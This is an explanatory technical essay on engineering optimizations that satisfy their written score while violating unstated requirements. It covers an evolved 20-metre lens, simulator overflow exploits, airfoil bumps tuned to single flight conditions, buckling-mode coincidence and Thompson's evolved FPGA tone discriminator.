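# Simulator-optimized engineering designs that violate unstated human constraints

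## How a computer searches for a design

In many branches of engineering, a computer does part of the designing. An engineer specifies what may vary, such as the thickness of a lens or the bends in an antenna wire, and chooses a number to improve, the score. A program then tries different combinations, computes how each would behave, and keeps those that score best. Specialists in optimization call the score the objective, and those in evolutionary computing, where the search imitates natural selection, call it the fitness function. A constraint is a written condition that every acceptable design must meet, whatever its score. The people who order a lens or a bracket also have requirements they never write down, because any colleague would already know them. The search has no access to these unstated requirements, so it sometimes returns a design that meets every constraint and scores best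 but is useless.

### The 20-metre lens

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand anecdotes from researchers, includes a much-repeated example from optics. An earlier paper had identified two families of lens design as probably optimal. An evolutionary search by Christian Gagné and colleagues at Université Laval in Quebec then found a system that beat both "by a factor of two". It met the formal specification but contained a lens over 20 metres thick.

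The thickness is right. The factor of two is wrong, at least for this lens.

Gagné's doctoral thesis, *Algorithmes évolutionnaires appliqués à la reconnaissance des formes et à la conception* (2005), gives the full prescription for the evolved lens. The first of its four glass elements is 20.3 metres thick and more than 18 metres across at the front. The second is 2.4 metres thick. The system measures a little over 23 metres from the front surface to the image, for a focal length of 10 centimetres. The search tried to shrink the blur spot, which has an average radius of 0.00167 mm, 23% smaller than the 0.00218 mm of the best lens that human designers had entered for the same problem.

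The team's other accounts agree with the thesis. In 2005 Thibault, Gagné and colleagues, in *Evolutionary Algorithms Applied to Lens Design*, called the evolved solutions "slightly better" than the human ones. The same paper has a "factor of almost two" in it, but for a different lens: a small imaging lens for an electronic sensor, which experts at Quebec's Institut national d'optique had designed for a client in about five working days. Most likely the two results ran together in the retelling. Lehman and colleagues cite a later journal article for their version, and Gagné, Beaulieu and colleagues (2007), in *Human-Competitive Lens System Design with Evolution Strategies*, the contest entry that presents the report behind that article, say that it draws on the same thesis chapter. The slides that Gagné and colleagues showed that July again give 23%. (All four members of the team are co-authors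 of the anecdote collection, so the slip is a little odd.)

The correction matters because a factor of two makes the absurd size look necessary for a large gain. The gain was modest and probably did not require the size. Three years earlier, Beaulieu, Gagné and Parizeau (2002) had tackled the same problem in *Lens System Design and Re-Engineering with Evolutionary Algorithms*, using a search that limited every thickness and gap to 250 mm. After a second program refined the best result, its blur was 0.0016 mm, and the printed thicknesses add up to a system about 59 cm long. They measured blur with different software from the thesis and warn of rounding errors at this scale, so the last digit is not a reliable basis for ranking the two lenses. But their lens performed about as well as the thesis's lens, which would not fit in a house.

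The monochromatic quartet was one of two puzzles for the 1990 International Lens Design Conference. It required a lens with four elements of BK7, an ordinary optical glass, with only spherical surfaces, a focal length of 100 mm and an f-number of 3. The lens had to work for light of a single wavelength arriving from up to 15 degrees off the axis. Distortion had to stay below 1%, and no part of the lens could clip the beam. The glass had to be at least 2 mm thick, but there was "no upper limit on the size of the lens".

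The organisers waived any limit on size in writing. Their statement also doesn't mention weight, cost, assembly or sensitivity to manufacturing errors, which is reasonable for a puzzle, since *1990 International Lens Design Conference lens design problems* (1991) presents both puzzles as something for participants to enjoy and learn from. According to *MQUARTET.LEN*, a page by the lens software maker Lambda Research, designers sent in 44 entries, and some of them used the freedom on size too. The best human lens has an element 23 centimetres thick, more than twice the lens's focal length. *Monochromatic quartet explained* (1992) sets out the reasoning behind one solution. It does not claim that the lens is practical and notes that the problem did not require it to be.

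Lehman and colleagues classify the lens as a case where experts failed to write something they knew into the score. Gagné himself calls the design rather eccentric and supposes a human designer would avoid it for obvious practical reasons, so the classification is fair as a description of the result, but it is less fair to the people who set the problem.

### The parts of the search

The lens example includes every part of a design search. The first part is the design variables, the numbers that the program may change. The lens had fifteen: seven surface curvatures, four glass thicknesses, three gaps, and the position of the stop, the opening that limits the beam. The program used these to calculate the last curvature, the size of the opening and the distance to the image, so that every candidate had the right focal length and f-number.

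How the variables translate into a physical object deserves more attention than it usually gets. Gagné's program stored each thickness as a plain number $\tilde t$ and converted it by

$$t = |10\,\tilde t\,| + 2 \ \text{mm}.$$

This builds in the 2 mm minimum but sets no maximum. At the start, the program drew every $\tilde t$ between −1 and 1, so no element began thicker than 12 mm. After that, the values could move outside this range.

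The score was the average blur at three angles, 0, 10.5 and 15 degrees, with lower values better. A simulator, a program that computes how a proposed design would behave physically, measures blur by sending a bundle of parallel rays through the lens and calculating how widely they scatter where they land. Gagné used CODE V, a commercial optics package. At each surface, the simulator applies the law of refraction, $n_1 \sin\theta_1 = n_2 \sin\theta_2$, where the $n$ are the refractive indices on either side and the $\theta$ are the angles of the ray. The law is the same whether the glass is 2 millimetres or 20 metres thick.

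The program enforced constraints with penalties. It gave any candidate with too much distortion, a clipped beam or an image on the wrong side of the last surface a score of 1000 plus further terms for its faults. A valid lens scores a small fraction of one, so any valid lens beat any invalid one. The extra terms let the program rank invalid lenses by how badly they failed.

### One generation

What remains is the search itself. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of designs, makes altered copies of them and lets the better-scoring ones stay. In Gagné's version a population held 50 lenses, and one generation went like this:

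1. The program picks one of the 50 at random as a parent and copies it.
2. It mutates the copy. Each variable $x_i$ carries its own step size $\sigma_i$, and the step size changes first:

$$\sigma_i' = \sigma_i\, e^{\tau' N(0,1)}\, e^{\tau N_i(0,1)}, \qquad x_i' = x_i + \sigma_i'\, N_i'(0,1).$$

Each $N$ is a random draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and $\tau$ and $\tau'$ are fixed constants. The child inherits its step sizes along with its variables, so step sizes that lead to good lenses tend to persist.
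3. It converts the fifteen numbers into a lens and traces rays through it.
4. It scores the lens. If the lens is valid, CODE V spends six seconds improving it with small adjustments, and the program scores it again.
5. Once there are 350 children, the program pools them with the 50 parents, ranks all 400, and keeps the best 50.

Five such populations ran in parallel for 250 generations, and two lenses from each migrated to a neighbouring population every generation. Each run produced 437,500 children and took about 167 hours on a desktop computer of the day. Many evolutionary algorithms also use recombination, which builds a child from the variables of two parents. The quartet search used only mutation, but Gagné added recombination for the imaging lens.

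Thickness does not directly affect the ranking in step 5. A child with a thicker front element ranked above a rival if it had slightly less blur, and the front element presumably reached 20 metres through many such small gains. Gagné repeated the whole experiment five times, and all five runs converged on the same family of designs.

Most lens software instead uses damped least squares, a gradient-based method. It starts from one design, calculates how a small change in each variable would affect the score, and steps in the direction of improvement. This takes far fewer trials than an evolutionary search. But it accepts only steps that lower the score, as Thibault and colleagues explain, so it often gets stuck in a local minimum, a design that no small change improves even though a better one exists elsewhere. An evolutionary search only needs to rank designs, and because it spreads many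 of them over the space and takes random jumps, it can reach regions that no downhill path from the starting design would lead to. (The six seconds in step 4 are a gradient search inside the evolutionary one.) An engineer who starts a gradient search from a sensible lens will often get back a similar lens that keeps many of the original's good qualities that the score does not measure, because the search stayed close to it. Gradients don't guarantee a practical design, though. Topology optimization, which decides point by point where a part should have material, also commonly relies on them and can still return shapes that no workshop can make.

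### Simulation and hardware

A simulator scored all of these lenses without anyone building them. The alternative is hardware evaluation, in which the experimenter builds or configures each candidate and measures it. Researchers who evolve circuits call this intrinsic evolution. It is impractical for lenses, because someone would have to grind the glass for 437,500 child designs. But it works for reconfigurable chips, where a new circuit needs only new switch settings, and one well-known experiment used it to evolve a circuit that tells two tones apart.

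Simulation and hardware evaluation go wrong in different ways. Physics simulators often run much faster than real time, as Lehman and colleagues point out, but they rarely match the world exactly. The difference between a design's behaviour in simulation and its behaviour when built is called the reality gap. Hardware evaluation has no such gap at the time of the test, because it measures the built design directly. It also excludes designs that nobody can build, because they never get a score. The 20-metre lens could not have survived the first generation if the candidates had been made in real glass. But a measurement covers only the object tested, at the temperature of the room, and a good result doesn't guarantee that another copy will perform as well, or that the same one will on another day.

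### Where a requirement gets lost

A requirement that an engineer has in mind can be lost at several stages before the design is finished. Identifying the stage matters because the remedies differ.

Sometimes the simulator gets the physics wrong. Lehman and colleagues report that a program for braking aircraft on a carrier deck earned perfect scores by creating a force so large that the number overflowed and the simulator recorded it as zero. The engineers had already included gentle braking in the score, so the remedy is to repair the simulator.

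In other cases the physics is right, but the search tests each design under too few conditions. The search for the imaging lens scored every candidate as if a factory would make it perfectly. Without manufacturing errors, the evolved lens had about half the blur of the experts' lens. Thibault and colleagues then simulated 20 copies of each lens with ordinary workshop errors, such as a tenth of a millimetre in the thickness of an element. On average, the errors increased the blur of the experts' lens by 300% and that of the evolved lens by 850%. An error in the thickness of the second element alone could increase the evolved lens's blur by 1500%. With these errors, nine in ten copies of the experts' lens would have a blur under 32 micrometres, compared with 63 micrometres for the evolved lens. Twenty copies is a small sample, but the difference is large. Robust optimization addresses this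 problem by scoring each design over a range of conditions or errors instead of at one nominal condition.

A requirement may also be easy to compute but missing from the program, as with the 20-metre lens. Its length is the sum of nine numbers that the program already had, so a limit would have taken one line of code. Such a limit worked in the imaging problem, where the client did specify a length and Gagné's program penalised anything over 119 mm from object to image. The best evolved lens came to 119.0 mm, right at the limit.

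The hardest requirements to write down concern what people can build, inspect, repair or understand. The second element of the evolved imaging lens is a thin curved shell of glass, about half a millimetre thick, and Gagné expected it to cause trouble in assembly. He remarks that a human designer naturally takes such things into account. The table of requirements for the real product set no minimum glass thickness, although the 1990 puzzle had one. Thibault and colleagues say that lens shape in general is hard to put into numbers and has more to do with the designer's personal feeling.

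The boundary between these last two groups can move. Thibault and colleagues suggest that the search could include manufacturing and assembly tolerances as a further criterion, which would turn part of that feeling into something a program can calculate. The big lens is also close to the boundary. The objection to it is that nobody could cast, mount or carry it, which is a fact about people and their workshops. But an engineer who knows this can exclude such a lens just by setting an upper limit in millimetres.

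## Designs that exploit simulation errors or untested conditions

### Errors in the simulator

An arresting gear stops an aircraft on a short length of runway. The aircraft's hook catches a cable, the cable pulls tape off two drums, and a computer sets the brake pressure on the drums. Robert Feldt, a software researcher at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, used an evolutionary algorithm to write control programs for that computer. Some of them produced the overflow that turned an enormous braking force into zero. (Lehman and colleagues put the gear on an aircraft carrier, but Feldt's own papers describe a runway.)

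*Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998) lists thorough requirements for a program that stops aircraft with a cable. The program should stop the aircraft close to a target distance and must stop it within 335 metres. It may put at most 360 kilonewtons on the cable and 2.8 g on the pilot, and it must respect the aircraft's structural limit. These requirements cover aircraft of 4 to 25 tonnes arriving at 30 to 100 metres per second. Stopping from 100 metres per second in 335 metres takes an average deceleration of about 1.5 g, so the task is possible, but the margin is not generous.

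The score was a sum of penalties, so a perfect program would score zero (Feldt, 1999, *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases*). A program that let the aircraft run off the end received 80% of the maximum penalty for that requirement, plus up to 20% more depending on how fast the aircraft was still going. The other requirements were scored similarly.

Feldt expected the search to need many generations, but according to Lehman and colleagues, it produced nearly perfect programs almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. The programs were creating a force at the hook too large for the simulator to store, and the stored value rolled over to zero. Zero is below every upper limit, so the hook, the cable and the pilot all appeared safe.

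Two details of this account are puzzling. First, it calls the error a floating-point overflow, but standard floating-point numbers that get too large become infinite instead of rolling over as integers do. Perhaps the simulator converted the force to an integer somewhere. Second, an aircraft with no force on it doesn't stop, and the published scoring formula included a heavy penalty for not stopping. The zero probably corrupted the record of the force without affecting the braking, at least for part of the run.

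For his published results, Feldt evolved 80 programs and tested each on 10,000 combinations of mass and speed. The best program failed on 392 combinations and the average program on 1,299. In his doctoral thesis, *Biomimetic Software Engineering Techniques for Dependability* (2002), Feldt concludes that the problem had been too hard for the algorithm. He noticed the error because the early scores were far better than the method could legitimately achieve.

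Feldt warns that the program that evaluates the candidates must be free of errors, because every candidate depends on it. His simulator also deliberately ignored inertia in the hydraulics and the bouncing of the aircraft on the elastic tape, so it would not penalize a controller that needs the brakes to respond instantly. These simplifications could cause the same kind of trouble on a real runway as a bug in the simulator.

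Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher, met a subtler error in the early 1990s. He was evolving virtual creatures made of connected blocks, and scored some of them on how well they swam. Lehman and colleagues say that some creatures reached unrealistic speeds by quickly twitching small body parts. The simulator used Euler's method, which moves everything forward by a short time step $h$ as if velocities and forces stayed constant during the step. A weight on a spring is enough to see what goes wrong. If $x$ is its position, $v$ its velocity and $\omega$ its natural frequency in radians per second, one Euler step is

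$$x_{n+1} = x_n + h\,v_n, \qquad v_{n+1} = v_n - h\,\omega^2 x_n .$$

The energy per unit mass is $E = \tfrac12(v^2 + \omega^2 x^2)$, which should stay constant because there is no motor and no friction. Substituting the new values gives

$$E_{n+1} = (1 + h^2\omega^2)\,E_n .$$

Every step adds energy, and the amount depends on the square of the frequency. With steps of a thousandth of a second, a weight on a spring that swings once a second gains about 4% in energy over one second, which a little simulated friction would hide. A weight that swings ten times a second multiplies its energy by about fifty in that second. Sims's creatures were more complicated, but Lehman and colleagues describe the same pattern, in which the method worked well for typical motion but errors built up when parts moved fast. Sims's finished system used a more accurate method that estimates its own error and shortens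 the step when necessary.

Nick Cheney and colleagues ran a search for soft robot designs in a simulator that saved computing time by taking larger time steps for robots with fewer cells, on the assumption that these were more stable. The search shrank the robots to a few cells. The time steps were then so large that the bottom cells could sink into the ground before the program detected a collision and pushed them out. These pushes added free energy, so the robots vibrated and drifted quickly across the floor. The team raised the minimum body size, added damping at the ground and changed how the simulator calculated the time step.

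William Punch, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, worked with physicists who wanted new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, similar to the buckyball, a hollow ball of sixty atoms. The physicists supplied a well-tested model of the forces between carbon atoms, and a search that scored arrangements by their computed energy put all of the atoms at the same point.

Real atoms repel each other strongly at short range, so this arrangement should have had a terrible score. The anecdote doesn't give the formula, but a textbook one, the Buckingham potential, shows how a respectable model can get this wrong. It gives two atoms at distance $r$ the energy

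$$V(r) = A\,e^{-Br} - \frac{C}{r^6}.$$

The first term is the repulsion and the second is the attraction. As $r$ approaches zero, the repulsion levels off at $A$ while the attraction grows without limit, so the energy is lowest when atoms sit on top of each other. Physicists who only put in sensible arrangements would never notice this error, because the balance between the two terms is realistic at normal distances.

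The physicists working with Punch patched their model to forbid overlapping atoms and ran the search again. It found more excellent energies, but with solutions that violated a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration. Sims kept patching his simulator and eventually got creatures that moved in physically possible ways. Patching can succeed, but one clean run doesn't guarantee that the next will be clean. Users normally test a model on designs they consider plausible, and the search isn't limited to those. Topology optimization, for example, can produce checkerboard patterns because the simulator overestimates their stiffness. Even when a simulator's errors are small, choosing the best-scoring of many designs tends to favour those it overrates.

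### An airfoil for one flight condition

*Pros and Cons of Airfoil Optimization* (Drela, 1998) gives a clear example of optimization in which the physics is right but the score covers too few conditions. It describes an attempt by Mark Drela, an aerodynamicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to improve the DAE-11 by numerical optimization. Drela had designed this airfoil (the cross-section of a wing) in 1987 for the human-powered aircraft Daedalus.

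The score was the drag coefficient, a measure of drag that allows for the size and speed of the wing. The lift coefficient does the same for lift, and it changes with speed, because a slower aircraft needs a higher one to stay up. Drela let the program move the surface in or out by a sum of waves,

$$\Delta n(s) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} G_k\,\frac1k \sin\!\left(\frac{k\pi s}{s_{\text{side}}}\right),$$

where $s$ is the distance along the upper or lower surface, $s_{\text{side}}$ is that surface's full length, and the $G_k$ are the design variables. The more waves there are, the finer the details that the program can shape. It used a gradient-based search.

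With only the lift fixed, the airfoil became extremely thin and its surfaces crossed at the rear, as Drela expected. Over several attempts, he added constraints until the results looked reasonable. Two set the thickness at 12.8% of the airfoil's length one third of the way back and 1.4% near the rear. Others fixed the angle of the trailing edge and prevented a chisel-shaped nose. He also had to constrain the wing's tendency to pitch its nose down, because the optimizer kept increasing it, which would have required a heavier wing.

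Drela then minimised drag at a single lift coefficient, 1.25. With 40 free shape variables, drag fell by 13%. (The two drag figures printed next to this percentage would give 16% and are ten times too large for the accompanying graph, so they probably contain a typing error.) But when he computed drag over the whole range of lift, it had improved only in a narrow range around 1.25, and each increase in the number of shape variables made that range narrower. He concluded that the "optimized" airfoils were getting considerably worse in practice.

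The optimized airfoil performed poorly away from the lift it was designed for because of a bump on its surface. At the low speeds of a human-powered aircraft, the smooth layer of air next to the wing often separates from it, becomes turbulent and reattaches further back. This leaves a pocket of slow air underneath, called a separation bubble, and the mixing where the flow reattaches causes drag. The optimizer filled the pocket with a bump of exactly the right size, but the bubble moves when the lift changes. At lower lift, the air separated from the bump itself and formed a bigger bubble than the original airfoil would have had. At higher lift, the flow became turbulent too far forward, the drag rose rapidly, and the wing soon stalled.

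Drela insists that the optimization gave the correct answer to the problem he had set. His simulator also computed the flow well at other lift coefficients when he asked for it, but the score had never included them.

So Drela included two conditions, lift coefficients of 1.0 and 1.5, the ends of the expected range. He gave the second twice the weight of the first so that the design would not sacrifice too much at high lift. The new airfoil, with about 60 shape variables, had two bumps and two dips in its drag curve. It was better than the first airfoil but still worse in practice than the DAE-11. He then used six lift coefficients from 0.8 to 1.6, slightly beyond the expected range at both ends. With 90 shape variables, the airfoil had six bumps, each placed to meet the separated air at one of the six conditions and help it reattach. Drela calls this a "rather silly" solution that even the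 most experienced aerodynamicist could not have foreseen.

The six-point airfoil had much smaller spikes, and apart from the bumps, successive designs were approaching a common shape that seemed slightly better than the DAE-11 at lower lift. But that shape had a strongly curved tail, a hollow on the upper surface and changes of curvature underneath, which would be difficult to build with the methods used for human-powered aircraft. Drela would have had to write new constraints and start again. The surfaces were also slightly wavy over most of their length, because tiny irregularities barely affect drag and optimizing the score did not remove them.

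His other example was the RAE-2822, a standard test airfoil for aircraft that fly just below the speed of sound. At these speeds, air can become supersonic over part of the wing and then slow abruptly in a shock wave, which adds drag. Drela minimised drag at 74% of the speed of sound (Mach 0.74). He first fixed the thickness at one position, and drag fell by 40%, but the wing became thin everywhere else, where the internal structure has to fit. He then replaced that constraint with one on the strain that bending would cause across the whole structure.

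Drag then fell by 37%, from 0.0178 to 0.0112, and the shock disappeared. Most of this gain, too, was limited to speeds near Mach 0.74. At lower speeds the new airfoil had much more drag than the old one. The cause was again a slight bump, this time at mid-length, which slowed the supersonic flow gradually at the design speed but produced strong shocks at other speeds. Adding Mach 0.68 to the score led to a second bump. When Drela scored the design at four speeds between Mach 0.68 and 0.76, he got an airfoil that he considered an attractive improvement on the original, although it still had four faint bumps, a thin trailing edge and an awkward hollow underneath.

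From these experiments he proposes that, for a smooth shape, the number of conditions in the score has to grow in proportion to the number of design variables. More variables allow finer bumps, and only more closely spaced conditions stop those bumps from improving the score. His method needed several times as many steps as it had variables, and every step required a flow calculation at each condition, so under this rule doubling the variables means about four times as many flow calculations. The rule is a hypothesis, since he did not run a case with 90 variables and 90 conditions to see whether the bumps vanished. The drag figures are also all computed. A bump that only just reaches the separated layer of air depends on the simulator placing that layer very accurately, so I trust the one-point gains less than the losses away from the design point.

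### Columns that buckle in two ways at once

Drela's score left out other flight conditions, and a score for structures under compression can similarly ignore that no real part is perfectly straight.

A slender column buckles, or suddenly bends sideways, when the load on it reaches a critical value. A thin-walled tube can also buckle locally, when its walls wrinkle while the tube as a whole stays straight. Each pattern of buckling, or mode, has its own critical load, and the lower of the two loads sets the strength of a perfect tube.

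Suppose a designer has a fixed amount of metal for a square tube of a given length. A wider tube resists bending better, so the stress at which it buckles as a whole rises with the square of its width. But widening the tube also makes its walls thinner, and the stress at which they wrinkle falls with the fourth power of the width. If the two stresses differ, the tube fails at the lower one, which the designer can raise by changing the width. The best width is therefore the one at which both modes occur together. Coincident modes save weight because no metal is used to prevent one kind of buckling after the other has already happened.

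Warner Koiter, a Dutch engineer, worked out in his 1945 doctoral thesis at Delft how small imperfections affect structures that buckle. Some structures can carry more load after they begin to buckle, and small flaws do them little harm. Others can carry less, and they lose strength according to

$$1 - \frac{P_{\max}}{P_c} \approx C\,\varepsilon^{p}, \qquad p = \tfrac12 \ \text{or}\ \tfrac23,$$

where $P_c$ is the critical load of the perfect structure, $P_{\max}$ is what the real one carries, $\varepsilon$ is the size of the imperfection and $C$ depends on the structure. The exponent is usually two-thirds if the structure behaves the same whichever way it buckles, and one-half if it doesn't. Fractional powers make small flaws surprisingly costly. With an exponent of one-half, reducing a flaw to a hundredth of its size still leaves a tenth of the loss.

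Michael Thompson and Giles Hunt applied this theory to optimization in the 1970s, notably in *Dangers of Structural Optimization* (1974). Two buckling modes that are harmless separately can interact when their critical loads are close, and the combination can be of the kind Koiter identified as dangerous. An optimizer that makes these loads coincide to save weight can therefore create sensitivity to imperfections.

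The square tube shows how. Let $\sigma$ be the average stress in the tube, $\sigma_E$ the stress at which it would bend as a whole and $\sigma_L$ the stress at which its walls would wrinkle. A slight initial bow makes the load bend the tube, which adds compression on the inner side of the curve. At low loads this extra stress is a small fraction $\eta$ of the average. As the load rises, the bow grows by a factor of $1/(1-\sigma/\sigma_E)$. The inner wall wrinkles when the total reaches $\sigma_L$:

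$$\sigma + \frac{\eta\,\sigma}{1-\sigma/\sigma_E} = \sigma_L .$$

If the modes coincide, so that $\sigma_E = \sigma_L = \sigma_c$, this becomes

$$\left(1-\frac{\sigma}{\sigma_c}\right)^2 = \eta\,\frac{\sigma}{\sigma_c},$$

and for small $\eta$ the loss of strength is about $\sqrt{\eta}$, which is Koiter's one-half power. For a thin square tube, $\eta$ is three times the bow divided by the width. A tube 100 mm wide that is a third of a millimetre out of straight has $\eta = 0.01$, and the equation gives a loss of 9.5%. If the tube had twice as much resistance to overall bending as to wrinkling, the same $\eta$ would cost only 1.9%.

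This simple model treats the first wrinkle as failure, which is reasonable when the modes coincide, because wrinkled walls lose much of their stiffness just when the tube needs all of it. If the designer keeps the amount of metal fixed and recalculates the best width with $\eta = 0.01$, the new tube is only about 1% narrower than the original and less than 1% stronger. The original optimizer therefore picked almost the right shape, but it overpredicted the tube's strength by about a tenth. With four times the bow, the tube would lose 18% of its predicted strength. A designer who relied on the prediction might leave too small a safety margin.

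### Scoring several conditions

The usual repair, as Bank, in *Comparing optimization under uncertainty and multi-point optimization for airfoil shape design*, describes it, is to minimise a weighted sum of the drag at several flight conditions. If $f(x,c_i)$ is the drag of design $x$ at condition $c_i$, the score is

$$\sum_i w_i\, f(x,c_i).$$

Someone has to choose the conditions and the weights $w_i$, and Drela found that neither choice was obvious in advance. He based his 1:2 weighting for the DAE-11 on experience with the problem, and his advice to sample slightly beyond the expected range on what he calls limited experience.

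A designer can also optimise for one condition and treat the others as constraints. *Application of numerical optimization to the design of advanced supercritical airfoils* minimises drag at a design speed close to the speed of sound while limiting drag at a second speed, and reports low-drag airfoils without increased drag at lower speeds. *Airfoil Optimization Using Practical Aerodynamic Design Requirements* compares weighting the conditions with constraining them, on a problem with 18 operating conditions for a hypothetical aircraft. One version adjusts the weights automatically, so that conditions away from the design point influence the result only as much as their requirements demand. The other gives those requirements to the program as explicit constraints. Constraints suit a requirement such as "the wing must not stall at this speed", because exceeding it has no benefit and the designer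 doesn't have to decide how much extra drag to accept in exchange for meeting it.

Twenty years after Drela's study, Poole, Allen and Rendall (2018), in *Comparison of Point Design and Range-Based Objectives for Transonic Aerofoil Optimization*, still described minimizing drag at one fixed design point as the most common airfoil optimization problem. They warned that it can produce shock-free wings that perform poorly under other conditions. Single-point scoring presumably persists partly because each added condition requires another flow calculation for every candidate.

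Worst-case scoring replaces the sum with the largest value,

$$\max_i f(x,c_i),$$

so that a design is only as good as its poorest result. Good performance at one condition can no longer compensate for a disaster at another, and nobody has to choose weights. The price is that an extreme condition that the product rarely meets can determine the whole design, at the expense of the conditions it meets every day. Somebody still has to decide how extreme the list should be.

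Worst-case scoring also protects only against the cases on the list. Scoring the worst result at six lift coefficients would leave the same gaps between them as Drela's weighted sum did, and a bump at each could still improve the score. The square tube is an even better example, because its strength is already a worst case, the lower of two critical stresses. Improving the worst of several results tends to make them equal, as it did with the tube's two buckling modes. The list contained both modes but no tube with a bow in it, so the optimizer made the tube sensitive to bowing. Adding some bowed tubes to the list would have corrected the predicted strength.

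The choice of test conditions may matter as much as their number. Feldt evolved each arresting program on 25 combinations of mass and speed before testing it on 10,000. In half of his settings the 25 lay on an even grid, and in the other half he drew them at random for each run. Averaging his results gives 1,487 failures per program for the grid and 1,111 for the random draws. This is only weak evidence that random draws work better, because the programs varied a great deal and half of the runs in each group came from only four settings.

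### Adding noise where the simulator is wrong

Nick Jakobi, who evolved robot controllers at the University of Sussex in the 1990s, used random noise to deal with the simulator's errors. In *Noise and the Reality Gap* (1995), he, Phil Husbands and Inman Harvey evolved controllers for a small wheeled robot in simulations with different amounts of noise on the sensors and motors, then ran them on the real robot. The controllers transferred best when the simulated noise matched the noise measured on the robot. Without noise, a controller could rely on the simulation repeating itself exactly, which a real robot never does. A controller could also come to depend on the noise if there was too much of it, for example to shake the robot out of a corner.

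In *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (1997), Jakobi turned this into a general method. The experimenter first decides which features of the world the behaviour should depend on and models those. Everything else is in the simulation only because the program needs some value to run. Jakobi varied these other features randomly between trials, so widely that a controller relying on them would often fail. He also varied the modelled features, but only enough to cover the likely difference between the simulation and reality. A controller can score well only by using the modelled features and tolerating errors in them.

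In one of his tests, a lamp shone on the robot from one side of the corridor in a T-shaped maze, and the robot had to turn towards that side at the junction. The simulation was deliberately crude and therefore fast, yet controllers evolved in it worked on the real robot. So the experimenter doesn't have to make the whole simulator accurate and only needs to know which parts are inaccurate and make those unreliable.

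The same idea could help prevent Drela's bumps. If the program drew new lift coefficients at every step, it would have no fixed conditions to fit bumps to, and each step could still use only a few flow calculations. But the score would vary between steps even for an unchanged airfoil, which would complicate a gradient-based search that stops when the score no longer improves.

However, noise helps only if it stops the exploit from raising the score on average. Varying the time step at random would not have stopped Sims's twitching swimmers, because the factor $1 + h^2\omega^2$ is greater than one for every step size, so twitching would have gained energy in every trial. The experimenter also has to know where the simulator is unreliable. Feldt had no reason to add noise to the force at the hook until the scores were too good to believe.

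## Circuits evolved on real chips

Researchers at the University of Sussex evolved the best-known circuits in the 1990s by scoring them on real chips, so there was no simulator to repair or add noise to. Even a perfect simulator of the same chip in the same room would have given the same scores and led to the same designs. The circuits relied on real physical conditions, such as the warmth of the laboratory and the test equipment on the bench, and the scores did not measure whether they worked anywhere else.

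### The tone discriminator

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip that users can rewire with software. It contains a grid of small logic cells, and a memory on the chip sets what each cell computes and which neighbours supply its inputs. Adrian Thompson's *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes the first circuit evolved directly on such a chip, a Xilinx XC6216. No memory setting could damage the chip, so the evolutionary program could try any of them.

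The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one. Ideally, its output would be 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. This is easy with a clock, or with a resistor and a capacitor to filter the signal, but Thompson allowed neither. A cell passes on a signal in less than 5 nanoseconds, while the tones repeat every 1 and 0.1 milliseconds. The circuit therefore had to distinguish periods at least 20,000 times longer than any single cell's delay, and many people thought this impossible.

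Thompson limited the search to a 10 by 10 corner of the chip and used a string of 1,800 bits to describe the 100 cells. The program started with 50 random strings. In each generation, it kept the best string unchanged and replaced the other 49 with offspring. The top-ranked string produced on average twice as many offspring as the middle one. The program recombined parents with a probability of 70% and changed an average of 2.7 bits per string.

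To score a string, the program loaded it onto the chip and fed in ten half-second bursts, five of each tone in random order. An integrator added up the output voltage during each burst. If $i_t$ is its reading for burst $t$, $S_1$ is the set of 1 kHz bursts and $S_{10}$ is the set of 10 kHz bursts, the score was proportional to

$$\left|\,k_1\sum_{t\in S_1} i_t \;-\; k_2\sum_{t\in S_{10}} i_t\,\right|, \qquad k_1=\frac{1}{30730.746},\quad k_2=\frac{1}{30527.973}.$$

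This grows with the difference between the average outputs for the two tones, and the absolute value lets either tone be the high one.

The experiment depended on the exact values of the two constants. A square wave is high half of the time at any frequency, so a plain wire from input to output should give the same average for both tones and score zero. But the integrator's readings for the two waves differed by about 0.7%. With equal constants, a wire scored slightly above zero, and the search got stuck on such useless circuits. Thompson measured the error and chose constants that cancelled it. He had also tried a cruder score that checked only whether the output was above or below the threshold for a logical 1, but that failed too. He stresses that a score has to reward very small improvements.

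The best circuit in the random starting population put out a constant 5 volts. By generation 220, the best one roughly copied its input, and by generation 1,100 its output stayed almost perfectly high for the 1 kHz tone but still copied the 10 kHz one. This orderly behaviour then gave way to very strange waveforms, which gradually became a clean output. The last unwanted spikes disappeared at around generation 4,100, and Thompson chose the best circuit of generation 5,000 as the final design. The whole run took two to three weeks, mostly because each test lasted five seconds.

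The strange waveforms arise because the circuit uses digital parts as analogue ones. A logic gate is a small group of transistors that amplifies so strongly that its output normally goes fully high or fully low. Digital designers follow rules that keep it in those two states. For example, they avoid loops in which a cell's output returns to its own input without a clock to control the timing. Thompson imposed none of these rules, and the finished circuit is full of such loops.

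### Inside the finished circuit

Thompson then worked out which of the 100 cells mattered. He traced every path that could lead to the output, which eliminated about half of the cells and wires. Next, a program picked cells at random, fixed their outputs at 0 or 1, and left them that way if the score did not fall. For the cells with the smallest effects, he watched the oscilloscope himself for several minutes at a time. In the end, 32 cells remained that he could not fix without harming the circuit. (Popular accounts often give 37.)

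Some of the 32 cells had no connected path to the output. Fixing the value of one of these in the top left corner caused only stray pulses or a slight delay when the tone changed. Fixing one at the bottom right severely disrupted the circuit, although no other cell used the value it computed. Thompson suspected that it affected the circuit through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling between neighbours. Two live connections also ran through that cell on their way elsewhere, so it was less isolated than the story usually implies. Later tests showed that all of the unconnected cells were on or right beside the route of signals whose timing was critical. When the experimenters varied the delays of those signals in a simulation, they got similar faults.

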